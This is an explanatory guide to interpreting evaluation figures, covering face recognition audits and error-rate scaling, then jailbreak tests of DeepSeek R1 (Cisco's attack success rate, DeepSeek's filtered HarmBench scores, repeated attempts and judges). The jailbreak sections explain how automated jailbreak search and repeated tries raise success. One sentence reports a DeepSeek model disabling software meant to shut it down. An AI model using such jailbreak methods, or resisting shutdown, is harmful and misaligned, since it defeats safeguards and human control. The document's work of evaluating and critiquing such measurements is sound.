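IBM did halve the error rate in a little over a year, which is good progress, but its competitors did far better under the same rule. From the first audit to the second, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Megvii, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Anyone who compared IBM's own 3.46% with the audit's figures for the other two would have thought that all three companies had largely fixed the problem.

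### How leaving out uncertain cases lowers an error rate

Suppose a program guesses the gender of 100 women. It is more than 99% confident about 70 of them and gets two of those wrong. It is less confident about the other 30 and gets 15 wrong. The error rate is 17% if every answer counts, but only 2.9% (2 out of 70) if answers at or below 99% confidence are left out. The program is the same in both cases, but the second rate excludes the 30 women it had trouble with.

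A program can reasonably decline to answer when it is unsure. Someone sorting a photo library, for example, may be happy to leave the doubtful pictures unsorted. But the 2.9% should then be reported with the share of photos that the program answered, which was 70%. IBM's 3.46% can't be interpreted without the equivalent figure. That share should also be reported separately for each group. If the program declined to answer for 30 of 100 darker-skinned women and only one of 100 lighter-skinned men, the error rates could look nearly equal even though the service was much less useful to the women.

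The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, sided with IBM on this question. Its *Note to Press* argued that the auditors had exaggerated the problem by treating unsure answers like confident ones, and cited IBM's 3.46% against 16.97% as evidence. ITIF mistakenly attributed the 16.97% to the first audit, but the comparison suits its argument because both figures describe the new service. The difference suggests that many of IBM's errors came with lower confidence. In Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini answered that software can be confident and wrong, and that people who use these products often keep the default settings.

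The auditors also left photos out of the error rate when a product failed to find a face in them. Buolamwini herself has pointed out that failing to detect darker faces is a major problem in this field and that studies often cover only the faces the software detected. If a product missed more darker faces than lighter ones, the audit would have made it look better than it was. The auditors applied this rule to every company, so it matters less for comparing two audits than a rule that only one company used.

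### Amazon's answer to the follow-up audit

The follow-up audit added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. Amazon's software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31.4% of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon replied in January 2019 with two tests of its own, reported in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

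In one test, Amazon took photos from parliamentary websites and searched for them in Megaface, a dataset of a million images. At a threshold of 99%, it found no false positives. The audit also used photos of lawmakers, but it measured how often the software calls a woman a man, while Amazon measured how often it mistakes one person for another. A program could get the gender of every darker-skinned woman wrong and still never match her with a stranger, so Amazon's zero doesn't contradict the 31.4% or show that it has improved. The test is a larger version of Amazon's 2018 answer to the ACLU, and again Amazon gave no miss rate.

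Amazon's other test did address the audit's question. Its software guessed the gender of more than 12,000 people, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The test used a version updated in November 2018, three months after the audit. Amazon didn't publish the error rates or the images, or say whether it had left out low-confidence answers, as IBM had. It also combined men and women within each ethnic group, which would halve a gap that affected only women. A gap as large as 31 points would still have been obvious, so the test is some evidence that the newer version did better, at least under Amazon's counting rule. Buolamwini replied that customers were sometimes still using older versions and asked how many had switched.

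Amazon's larger argument was that the audit was the wrong test for police use. Amazon classes guessing someone's gender as facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, which compares faces. AWS wrote that the two rely on different technology and training data, so errors in one can't measure the accuracy of the other. ITIF agreed, adding that police don't use software to work out the gender of the people they meet.

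They are right that a 31.4% error rate for classifying gender can't be converted into a rate of false matches in police searches. But AWS accused the researchers of using facial analysis as a proxy for recognition, while ITIF mostly blamed news coverage and observed that the study hardly mentioned recognition. If ITIF is right, Amazon was rebutting the news coverage more than the audit.

Other researchers thought the separation was too sharp. A group that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Buolamwini added that police can use gender to narrow a search, so a wrong gender label could exclude the right person.

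NIST's results later in 2019 gave some support to the researchers' concern as it applied to face matching in general. NIST tested 189 algorithms on whether two photos show the same person, and found false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. But NIST tested face matching directly, and Rekognition was not among the algorithms. Amazon could have run the same kind of test on its parliamentary photos by grouping them by skin type and reporting false matches at several thresholds, including some low enough to produce errors.

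## Put two face recognition results on one scale

The ACLU got 28 false matches with a gallery of 25,000 photos, and Amazon got none with more than 850,000. The tests used different thresholds and different faces, but a reader can still estimate how many false matches the ACLU's settings would have produced in a gallery as large as Amazon's. That estimate shows how much Amazon's other changes must have reduced the number of false matches.

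### Scaling a result to another gallery

The scaling uses NIST's gallery-size formula. With *p* as the chance that one comparison with a stranger's photo scores above the threshold, and *N* as the number of photos, the false positive identification rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The ACLU's rate was 28/535, or 5.2%, with *N* = 25,000. Working backwards,

*p* = 1 − (1 − 28/535)^(1/25,000) ≈ 0.00000215

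which is about 2.15 false matches per million comparisons. At the same threshold, a gallery of 850,000 photos would produce a false match for 84% of the members, or about 449 of the 535. In a gallery of 2.8 billion, the size of Clearview's in 2019, practically every search would return a stranger. The average number of strangers per search is *N* × *p*, which comes to about 6,000.

If the software scores each pair of faces separately, adding photos to a gallery can create false matches but can't remove any. So when the same software produces no false matches in a larger gallery, the cause must be a stricter threshold, different images or a different question. Amazon's zero probably came mostly from the threshold, since Comparitech later went from about 100 false matches to none by changing only that setting. Clearview's panel used different software and also asked a different question, because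 the legislators' photos were in the gallery.

The formula also converts results from tests that compare pairs of photos. AWS later reported that Rekognition rejected at least 99.9998% of pairs showing different people, which allows up to two false matches per million comparisons. In a gallery of 25,000, that would mean a false match in up to 4.9% of searches, almost the ACLU's rate. The true figure may well be better than the minimum AWS gave, and Comparitech's finding of no false matches at a similar threshold suggests that it is.

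To keep the false positive identification rate at 1% with a gallery of 2.8 billion photos, *p* would have to be about one in 280 billion. Clearview now claims more than 70 billion images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. For a gallery of that size, *p* would have to be about one in 7 trillion.

### Why the scaled figures are only rough

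The ACLU searched for only 535 people, so its 28 false matches are consistent with a true rate from about 3.5% to 7.5%. That uncertainty alone puts the estimate for 850,000 photos between about 380 and 500 members.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats every comparison as independent and equally likely to produce a false match. Galleries often hold several photos of one person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use to search custody photos, used a gallery of about 180,000 images showing about 116,000 people. If one photo of a stranger resembles the probe, the stranger's other photos probably do too, so false matches are concentrated in fewer searches than the formula predicts. Photos of relatives are also more likely to match falsely. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins,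 whose photos scored about as high against each other as two photos of the same person usually do.

Software also confuses some people with strangers much more often than it does others. At one threshold in the laboratory's test, the false positive identification rate ranged from 0% for white men to 9.9% for Black women, with an average of 3.1% across six groups. If everyone had the average rate, a gallery 34 times as large, which is how Amazon's compared with the ACLU's, would raise it to 66%. Applying the formula to each group separately and averaging the results gives only 44%, because many of the extra false matches go to people who already had one, while people the software rarely confuses with anyone still seldom get one.

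Some software adjusts each score according to what else is in the gallery, so *p* changes with the gallery. NIST warns in its evaluation of iris recognition that such scores aren't truly one-to-one.

The figure of 449 is therefore probably too high. It's still useful, because no plausible correction brings it anywhere near zero.

### What zero errors can prove

The calculation that gave a limit of 0.57% for 520 clean jailbreak requests also works for face searches. After zero errors in *n* independent searches, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

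Amazon had no false matches in 535 searches, which therefore puts its false positive identification rate below 0.56%. With 850,000 photos, *p* was below about 6.6 per billion, about 300 times lower than at the ACLU's settings. Amazon's result is good evidence that its settings made false matches far rarer.

Amazon's finding of no false matches is much weaker evidence about any one group. About 107 members of Congress were people of color, so the upper limit on their false match rate is 2.8%. If their true rate had been 1%, Amazon would still have seen no false matches among them about a third of the time.

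Clearview's panel ran no non-mated searches, so *n* is zero and its results are compatible with any false positive identification rate up to 100%. The 834 clean searches instead put a limit of about 0.36% on how often a wrong person reaches the top two when the search is for a legislator with photos online.

### One test at five thresholds

The laboratory's test shows how misses and false positives trade off, because it measured both at several thresholds. The software was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The probes showed 401 people, most of them recruited from acting and extras agencies and some of them police cadets, and the photos were generally good. They provided 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the mated searches. With a threshold, the results were as follows:

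| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive identification rate | Same, Black women | Same, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 is worthwhile because it eliminates more than 90% of the false positives and increases the miss rate by less than one percentage point. Raising it again to 0.90 eliminates the remaining false positives but makes misses eight times as common. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 99.8% hit rate or a 0% false positive rate from this test, but the software never achieved both at the same threshold.

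The racial disparity also depends on the threshold. At 0.80, Black women got false matches almost 100 times as often as white women. At 0.70, they got them only about five times as often, though the gap in percentage points was nearly six times as wide as at 0.80. At 0.90, there was no gap because there were no false matches.

By then the disparity had moved to the misses. At 0.90 the software missed 2.1% of Asian people, 8.7% of white people and 13.1% of Black people, including 17.0% of Black men. A false positive can turn someone in the database into a suspect, while a miss usually spares the person in the probe. But if a company reports zero false positives and doesn't report its miss rate, as Amazon did, its software could have a large disparity in misses without anyone seeing it.

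The true rate at 0.90 could be higher than the observed zero. If all 3,914 searches are independent, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.08%. But photos of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, and counting people instead of searches raises the limit to 0.75%. For the 60 Black women, it is about 5%.

### From the laboratory to the police database

The Home Office published the test in December 2025. Its *Summary* didn't give the police setting behind the hit rate of over 99%, and Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose the current threshold. But the table narrows it down, because the hit rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where at least 2.7% of non-mated searches returned a stranger. The Home Office left that rate out of its summary, which says only that the software is more likely to wrongly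 include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

The real database is also much larger, with about 19 million photos, over 100 times as many as the laboratory's gallery. Police search it about 25,000 times a month. For a database that large, the formula raises the laboratory's 2.7% at 0.80 to 94%, and the 0.08% ceiling at 0.90 to about 8%.

The 94% looks far too high. Before police chiefs raised the threshold in September 2024, only 56% of all searches returned a possible match, including searches for people who were in the database. If police have since gone back to the same setting, and it is 0.80 or lower, the formula greatly overestimates the rate. One likely reason is that photos from security cameras and phones get lower scores against everybody. Another is that the laboratory used roughly similar numbers of people from each ethnic group, while most people whom police arrest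 are white men. When the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrest figures, the share of non-mated searches that returned anyone at a threshold of 0.70 fell from 34% to 13%.

Poor photos also make it hard to judge the chiefs' decision to reverse the stricter threshold a month later. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. In practice, three quarters of the police searches that had returned somebody no longer did. Either most of the lost results were strangers, or many true matches had low scores. The second is a serious possibility, because NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to tell a true match from a false one, so a person had to decide.

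British police ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the vendor CaraComp, reports these figures from inspectors' findings. Nobody can convert the 74% into a miss rate or a false positive rate without knowing how many of the people searched for were in the database.

### Comparing products at the same false positive rate

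A tester can fairly compare two companies' products even though their thresholds are on different scales. The tester runs both products on the same photos, sets each threshold so that both have the same false positive identification rate, and compares the misses.

The National Physical Laboratory used the same set of photos to test Cognitec's and Idemia's software, so the two results can be compared directly. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software had no false positives but missed 8.1% of people. Idemia's software could also avoid all false positives, and it missed nobody. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9. So the comparison is fair to the product police were using, but not necessarily to the one Cognitec sells now.

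NIST's identification mode puts results for hundreds of algorithms on one scale. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes an earlier round in which 45 of 105 algorithms were more than 99% accurate on 1.6 million mugshots, with the false positive identification rate held to 0.3%. That level of accuracy is now ordinary, since Clearview's algorithm comfortably exceeded it in the March 2026 results but ranked only 84th.

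With 1.6 million photos, a rate of 0.3% corresponds to a *p* of about 1.9 per billion, more than 1,000 times lower than in the ACLU's test. But if someone kept that threshold and searched 2.8 billion photos, the formula predicts that each search would return about five strangers. NIST's largest gallery has 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that it ranked first in all the mugshot identification tests. A top ranking in those tests is strong evidence about searches of national police databases, but much weaker evidence about a search of the whole web.

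To compare demographic groups, NIST has to use a threshold that allows some errors, because without errors the groups' error rates would all be zero. In its 2019 work on demographics, NIST set the threshold so that white men had a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, 3% or 30%. Other groups' rates at the same threshold show how much better or worse the software does on them.

CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best system in March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are two extreme groups, and such a ratio can change greatly with the threshold, as the Cognitec results show. A reader should ask for the two rates behind the ratio, because it could come from 1 and 358 false matches per million searches or from rates of 0.1% and 35.8%.

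### Choosing what to divide by

The same number of errors can give very different error rates, depending on what it is divided by. The ACLU's 28 false matches are 5.2% of its 535 searches but 0.0002% of the 13.4 million comparisons in those searches. If nobody in Congress was among the arrest photos, 100% of the matches Rekognition returned were wrong.

The same choice comes up with live face recognition, in which cameras scan people in the street and alert officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives figures for London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25. The system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct and 10 were wrong. POST puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces. The two calculations are

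10 ÷ 3,300,000 ≈ 0.0003%

10 ÷ 2,077 ≈ 0.48%

The system wrongly flags about three in every million faces it scans, and about one in 200 of its alerts is wrong. Police can correctly cite the first rate and a critic the second, although the second is about 1,600 times the first. The rate per face matters to someone deciding whether to worry about walking past the cameras, while the rate per alert matters to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody.

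Both numbers are low here, but the rate per alert depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. By these figures, the Met's cameras correctly flagged about 620 people per million faces. If a crowd of a million included only three wanted people, the same software would be wrong in half of its alerts at the same false positive rate. Critics could then cite a 50% error rate while police still cited 0.0003%.

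A recent trial on London's railways is closer to that situation. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The error rate per face is below 0.0002%, which is lower than the Met's. The error rate per alert would be 100% if the false match was the only alert, and 1% if there were a hundred alerts.

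Neither rate includes the wanted people the cameras failed to recognize, because in an ordinary deployment nobody knows who they were. To measure misses, police could put volunteers' photos on the watchlist, have the volunteers walk past the cameras, and count how many the system flags.

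## Check a jailbreak result: requests, attack, safeguards, attempts and judge

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released for anyone to download. They drew their requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark with 400 harmful text requests, and reported a 100% attack success rate. In September, DeepSeek published a safety appendix to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reported a HarmBench safety score of 89.3% for R1.

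DeepSeek didn't present its score as an answer to Cisco. But anyone who saw only the two numbers would think that R1 had gone from failing every request to passing about nine in ten. In fact, almost every setting was different:

| | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50, chosen at random from 400 | Not stated, probably 300 |
| Attack | Automated search for a jailbreak | None |
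| Safeguards | Not stated | DeepSeek's filter, on or off |
| Attempts | Any jailbreak found counts, number of tries not stated | Not stated, probably one answer per request |
| Judge | Automatic refusal detection, with human checks | GPT-4o |
| Requests failed | 100% | 10.7% with the filter, 65.0% without |

The 89.3% score is for R1 behind a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own online service. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0%, which DeepSeek printed in parentheses next to the higher figure. DeepSeek also sent the HarmBench requests unmodified and tested jailbreaks separately. Its results are compatible with Cisco's finding that R1 failed every request when jailbroken, since R1 without the filter failed about two thirds of the unmodified requests.

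Both parties had an interest in the outcome. Cisco sells an AI security product, AI Defense, and used a method similar to the product's own testing. Its post also urged businesses to buy third-party protection for their AI systems. DeepSeek graded its own model, although it deserves credit for publishing the unflattering 35.0%.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because most such rates count the goals achieved rather than the attacks that succeeded. Fortune's headline on an article by Dyos (2025), *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, could easily lead readers to think that every attempt worked, but Cisco measured the share of requests for which it found a jailbreak, however many attempts that took.

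### How much do song lyrics explain?

DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 did much worse than other models on HarmBench. It blamed questions about intellectual property and gave the example that R1 doesn't refuse to write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

This explanation must apply mainly to the score without the filter. With the filter, R1 scored 89.3%, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.3%), OpenAI's o1 (84.0%) and GPT-4o (72.7%), so there was no gap to explain.

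Copyright requests can account for at most about half of R1's HarmBench failures. DeepSeek probably used 300 requests, because all ten HarmBench scores in its table match a whole number of requests out of 300, after rounding. That would be very unlikely by chance. R1's score of 35.0% means it failed 195 of the 300. HarmBench has 100 copyright requests, so even if R1 failed every one, it also failed 95 of the other 200. If DeepSeek used all 400 HarmBench requests, copyright's maximum share is smaller.

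With the filter on, R1 failed only about 32 requests. All of those could have been about copyright, so the explanation may be right for this score, but this score didn't need explaining.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also reported R1's score with this reasoning left out, which raised the score without the filter from 35.0% to 58.0%. Apparently about a third of the failures were only in the reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, harmful instructions there are as useful to them as in the answer, so the lower score is the right one.

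### Safeguards: what the filter did

The best evidence on how to reconcile the two results comes from a different part of DeepSeek's appendix. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It put them to R1 both plainly and combined with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232, and scored R1 with and without the filter. These were the shares of unsafe answers:

| | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
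|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

This is close to a bridge run, because each step in the table changes little except one setting. Adding jailbreaks to the unprotected model raised the unsafe share by about 61 percentage points, and then adding the filter lowered it by about 82. DeepSeek adjusted the judge's instructions for the jailbreak test, so comparing columns isolates a single setting less well than comparing rows.

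The 85.9% figure supports Cisco's finding, because DeepSeek used its own questions, attacks and judge and still found that R1 by itself fails against most jailbreaks. It also serves as a known-failing control, since it shows that DeepSeek's jailbreak test could detect a bad result.

The filter has two stages. It first checks each request against a list of keywords. If there is a match, another model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the conversation and decides whether to withdraw it. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it on their own computer doesn't get this filter, and DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar one. The relevant figure for DeepSeek's own service is therefore the one with the filter, while a company planning to run R1 itself should look at the one without. Cisco did not state whether it used DeepSeek's service or a separate copy of the model. (Safeguards can also include added system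 prompts, an issue with xAI's reports.)

A low unsafe rate doesn't necessarily mean that the service gave good answers. With the filter on, DeepSeek's service rejected 87.3% of the questions that contained a jailbreak. DeepSeek counted rejections differently in different parts of the appendix:

- On HarmBench, a rejection by the filter counted as safe.
- On DeepSeek's own questions, a rejection was neither safe nor unsafe but something in between.
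- In a test covering 50 languages, a safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none.

Each rule is defensible, but a filter that rejected every request would score 100% under the HarmBench rule, just as a face search that never returned anyone would have no false matches. The filter's equivalent of the search's miss rate is how often it blocks harmless requests, and DeepSeek gave no figure for that.

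A safeguard can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on harmless questions. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested a simple filter that screens a model's answers. Across six models, it cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points. This was a crude filter, and DeepSeek's may do much better, but a reader can't tell without a test on harmless requests.

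### Did R1's training make it less safe?

Cisco's test did not support its suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". To show that the training was responsible, Cisco would have needed to compare DeepSeek's model with a similar one trained differently. One commenter on the post asked how confident Cisco was, and others pointed out that some American models had also done badly, including one who put ChatGPT's rate at 86%.

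DeepSeek's V3 and R1 started from the same base model and differ in their later training. Without the filter, V3 scored 67.0% on HarmBench, where higher is safer, and R1 scored 35.0%. V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of jailbreak questions, compared with 85.9% for R1. The academic study *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

So Cisco was probably right that something in R1's later training left it less safe, but it's less clear what. Training a model to reason could weaken its refusals, or DeepSeek could have done less safety training on R1, which is how the academic researchers explained its high rate of harmful answers.

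### Later tests of DeepSeek's models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI doesn't sell security software or build models, but it isn't quite neutral, because it is an American agency comparing American products with a Chinese competitor's.

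CAISI also handled a changed rerun well. In December 2025 it published results from its test of whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, using more questions than in its DeepSeek report. NIST (2025) warned in a note under the chart that the scores were "not directly comparable" to the earlier ones, and a one-sentence warning like this would prevent many of the misreadings in this field.

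CAISI's most recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model covered V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* mainly found that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the best available, which doesn't show how well it refuses requests. The closest evidence on refusals is from FAR.AI, whose *Security Stress Test* reported that a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

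So DeepSeek had not closed a publicly known weakness. But one jailbreak can't show whether V4 Pro resists others better than R1 did. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These are different failures from answering a HarmBench request, so an improvement in one is weak evidence of an improvement in the other.

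### Requests

A small random sample is often good enough. Cisco used only 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests, but this was not a serious weakness. The model failed on all 50, so by the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate across the full set is at least 94% with 95% confidence, for the same attack and judge.

How the tester chose the requests usually matters more. Hong and colleagues used 100 requests. In earlier trials, models had readily answered half of them and mostly refused the other half. This mix is sensible for testing both attacks and defenses, but the resulting rates don't describe harmful requests in general. Someone who kept only the mostly refused requests could report much lower rates for the same models.

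The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten requests about political activities from Chu and colleagues' study and checked them against OpenAI's actual policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political uses. Many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

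HarmBench has a milder version of this problem. Writing out a song's lyrics, which may infringe copyright, and helping a cybercriminal count equally in a single score, though few people would consider them equally serious. If DeepSeek had published R1's results by category, readers could see how many failures were about lyrics.

### The attack

Hong and colleagues ran the same 16 attacks on a range of models. The table gives some of their results, without any added defense:

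| Model | Plain requests | Average of 16 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 71.0% |

Most of the attacks almost never worked on GPT-5.2. A company could pick one of those, report a rate near zero, and truthfully say it used a published jailbreak, while a critic could report 41.8% by picking the most successful attack. The average is better for comparing models under a standard set of attacks, but an attacker with access to all 16 will use whichever works.

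Readers can't tell exactly what a tester did from the name of the attack alone, because some attacks use a second language model as a helper, and the helper can vary. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper in one such attack on the small model Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose from 27% to 61%.

A report should include the rate of harmful answers to plain requests, as Ministral-8B's results show. The model answered more than half of the plain harmful requests but a much smaller share of those altered by the attack, in some cases because the small model couldn't interpret the altered request. Its low rate under attack offers no protection, since anyone who wants a harmful answer can ask for it without an attack.

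Defenses that pass a fixed list of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attacks designed without regard to a defense can make that defense look stronger than it is.

### Attempts

If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

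1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. This is the gallery-size formula with tries in place of photos.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The right number of tries depends on who the attacker is. A curious teenager may give up after three, while a script can run all night. Providers can also suspend accounts that keep trying, which a test may not simulate. A company should therefore report the rate for several numbers of tries, such as 1, 10 and 100, so that readers can pick the one closest to their situation. If it reports the rate for only one number, it should state that number.

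The formula applies to a single request, and using it on an average can give a very inaccurate result. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests on the first try. If every request has a 20% chance of being answered on each try, the model will have answered practically all of them after 49 tries. If the model instead always answers the same fifth of the requests and never answers the rest, the rate after 49 tries is still 20%.

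Chouldechova and colleagues found real models between these extremes. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 under 49 combinations of settings for how the model picks its words, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each combination. One of these settings, temperature, controls how random the choice of words is. The share of requests that succeeded on a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from having practically no chance of success to having a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

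They ran this experiment because of an earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded 89% of the time and an established one only 31% of the time. Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers to each request with the new attack and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, but they generated only one answer per request with the established attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new attack may still be better, but the comparison doesn't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggested giving the established attack 392 tries as well.

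Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a clever attack. Repeated plain requests scored 0.83 on Llama 2, while the best of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues had tried on the model scored 0.88, and many of the others scored below 0.6. The judges differed, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Anyone who claims that a new attack is powerful should show that it beats asking the same question fifty times.

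Cisco ran R1 at temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely word each time and repeating a request should give much the same answer. Cisco called this the most conservative setting, and it rules out successes from lucky sampling. But it doesn't limit how many different jailbreaks the automated search could try on each request. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50, but the number of tries would have been more informative.

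### The judge

HarmBench comes with its own judge, a language model that reads a request and an answer and classifies whether the answer fulfills the request. After a jailbreak, the tester could show the judge either the original request or the altered version that the model being tested received.

Hong and colleagues tried both on the same saved answers. The answers came from one attack on Qwen3-8B, run with four different helper models. They also had GPT-4.1 mini judge the answers without seeing any request. These are the shares that each judge marked as harmful:

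| Helper model | HarmBench judge, altered request | HarmBench judge, original request | GPT-4.1 mini, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The choice of request changed the rate by 71 to 87 percentage points, even though the answers were identical. A company could report 6% and a critic 93%, and both could truthfully say they used the HarmBench judge.

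Hong and colleagues suspect that a judge given the altered request may count harmful material from the attack itself, and that a judge given only the original request may miss a harmful answer to a reworded question. They preferred the judge given only the answer, which seems reasonable, but no humans labeled the answers, so nobody knows which of the three columns is most accurate.

This makes DeepSeek's decision to replace the HarmBench judge easier to defend. DeepSeek found the official judge unreliable because it uses a fairly small model, Llama 2 13B, and switched to GPT-4o. The switch could be a real correction, but DeepSeek published no score from the official judge, so readers can't tell how much it changed R1's result or in which direction.

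Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship

reported rate = *hα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

where *α* is the true share of harmful answers, *h* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second system the figures are 90% and 30%.

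If someone has measured *h* and *f* by having people check a sample, the true rate can be recovered:

*α* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

For the second system, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. It requires separate values of *h* and *f* for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies rarely report them.

Without those values, even a ranking can be wrong. In one study they cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

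Judge errors matter most when the reported rate is low. DeepSeek checked GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of its own test questions and found that people agreed with more than 95% of them. An error rate below 5% can't explain why R1 alone failed 85.9% of the time under attack, so the finding that it does badly holds. But the 4.3% rate with the filter is uncertain, because most of those unsafe verdicts could be mistakes, or the judge could have missed as many harmful answers as it found.

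### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each test measure its quantity accurately. They compare breaking the first condition to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one. More patients or a better statistical test wouldn't make those two survival rates comparable.

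To check for coherence, a reader can write out in one sentence what each number estimates. For the DeepSeek pair, the sentences are roughly these:

- Cisco estimated how often an automated search can find a jailbreak that makes R1 answer a HarmBench request.
- DeepSeek estimated how often its filtered service gives a safe response when someone sends a HarmBench request plainly.

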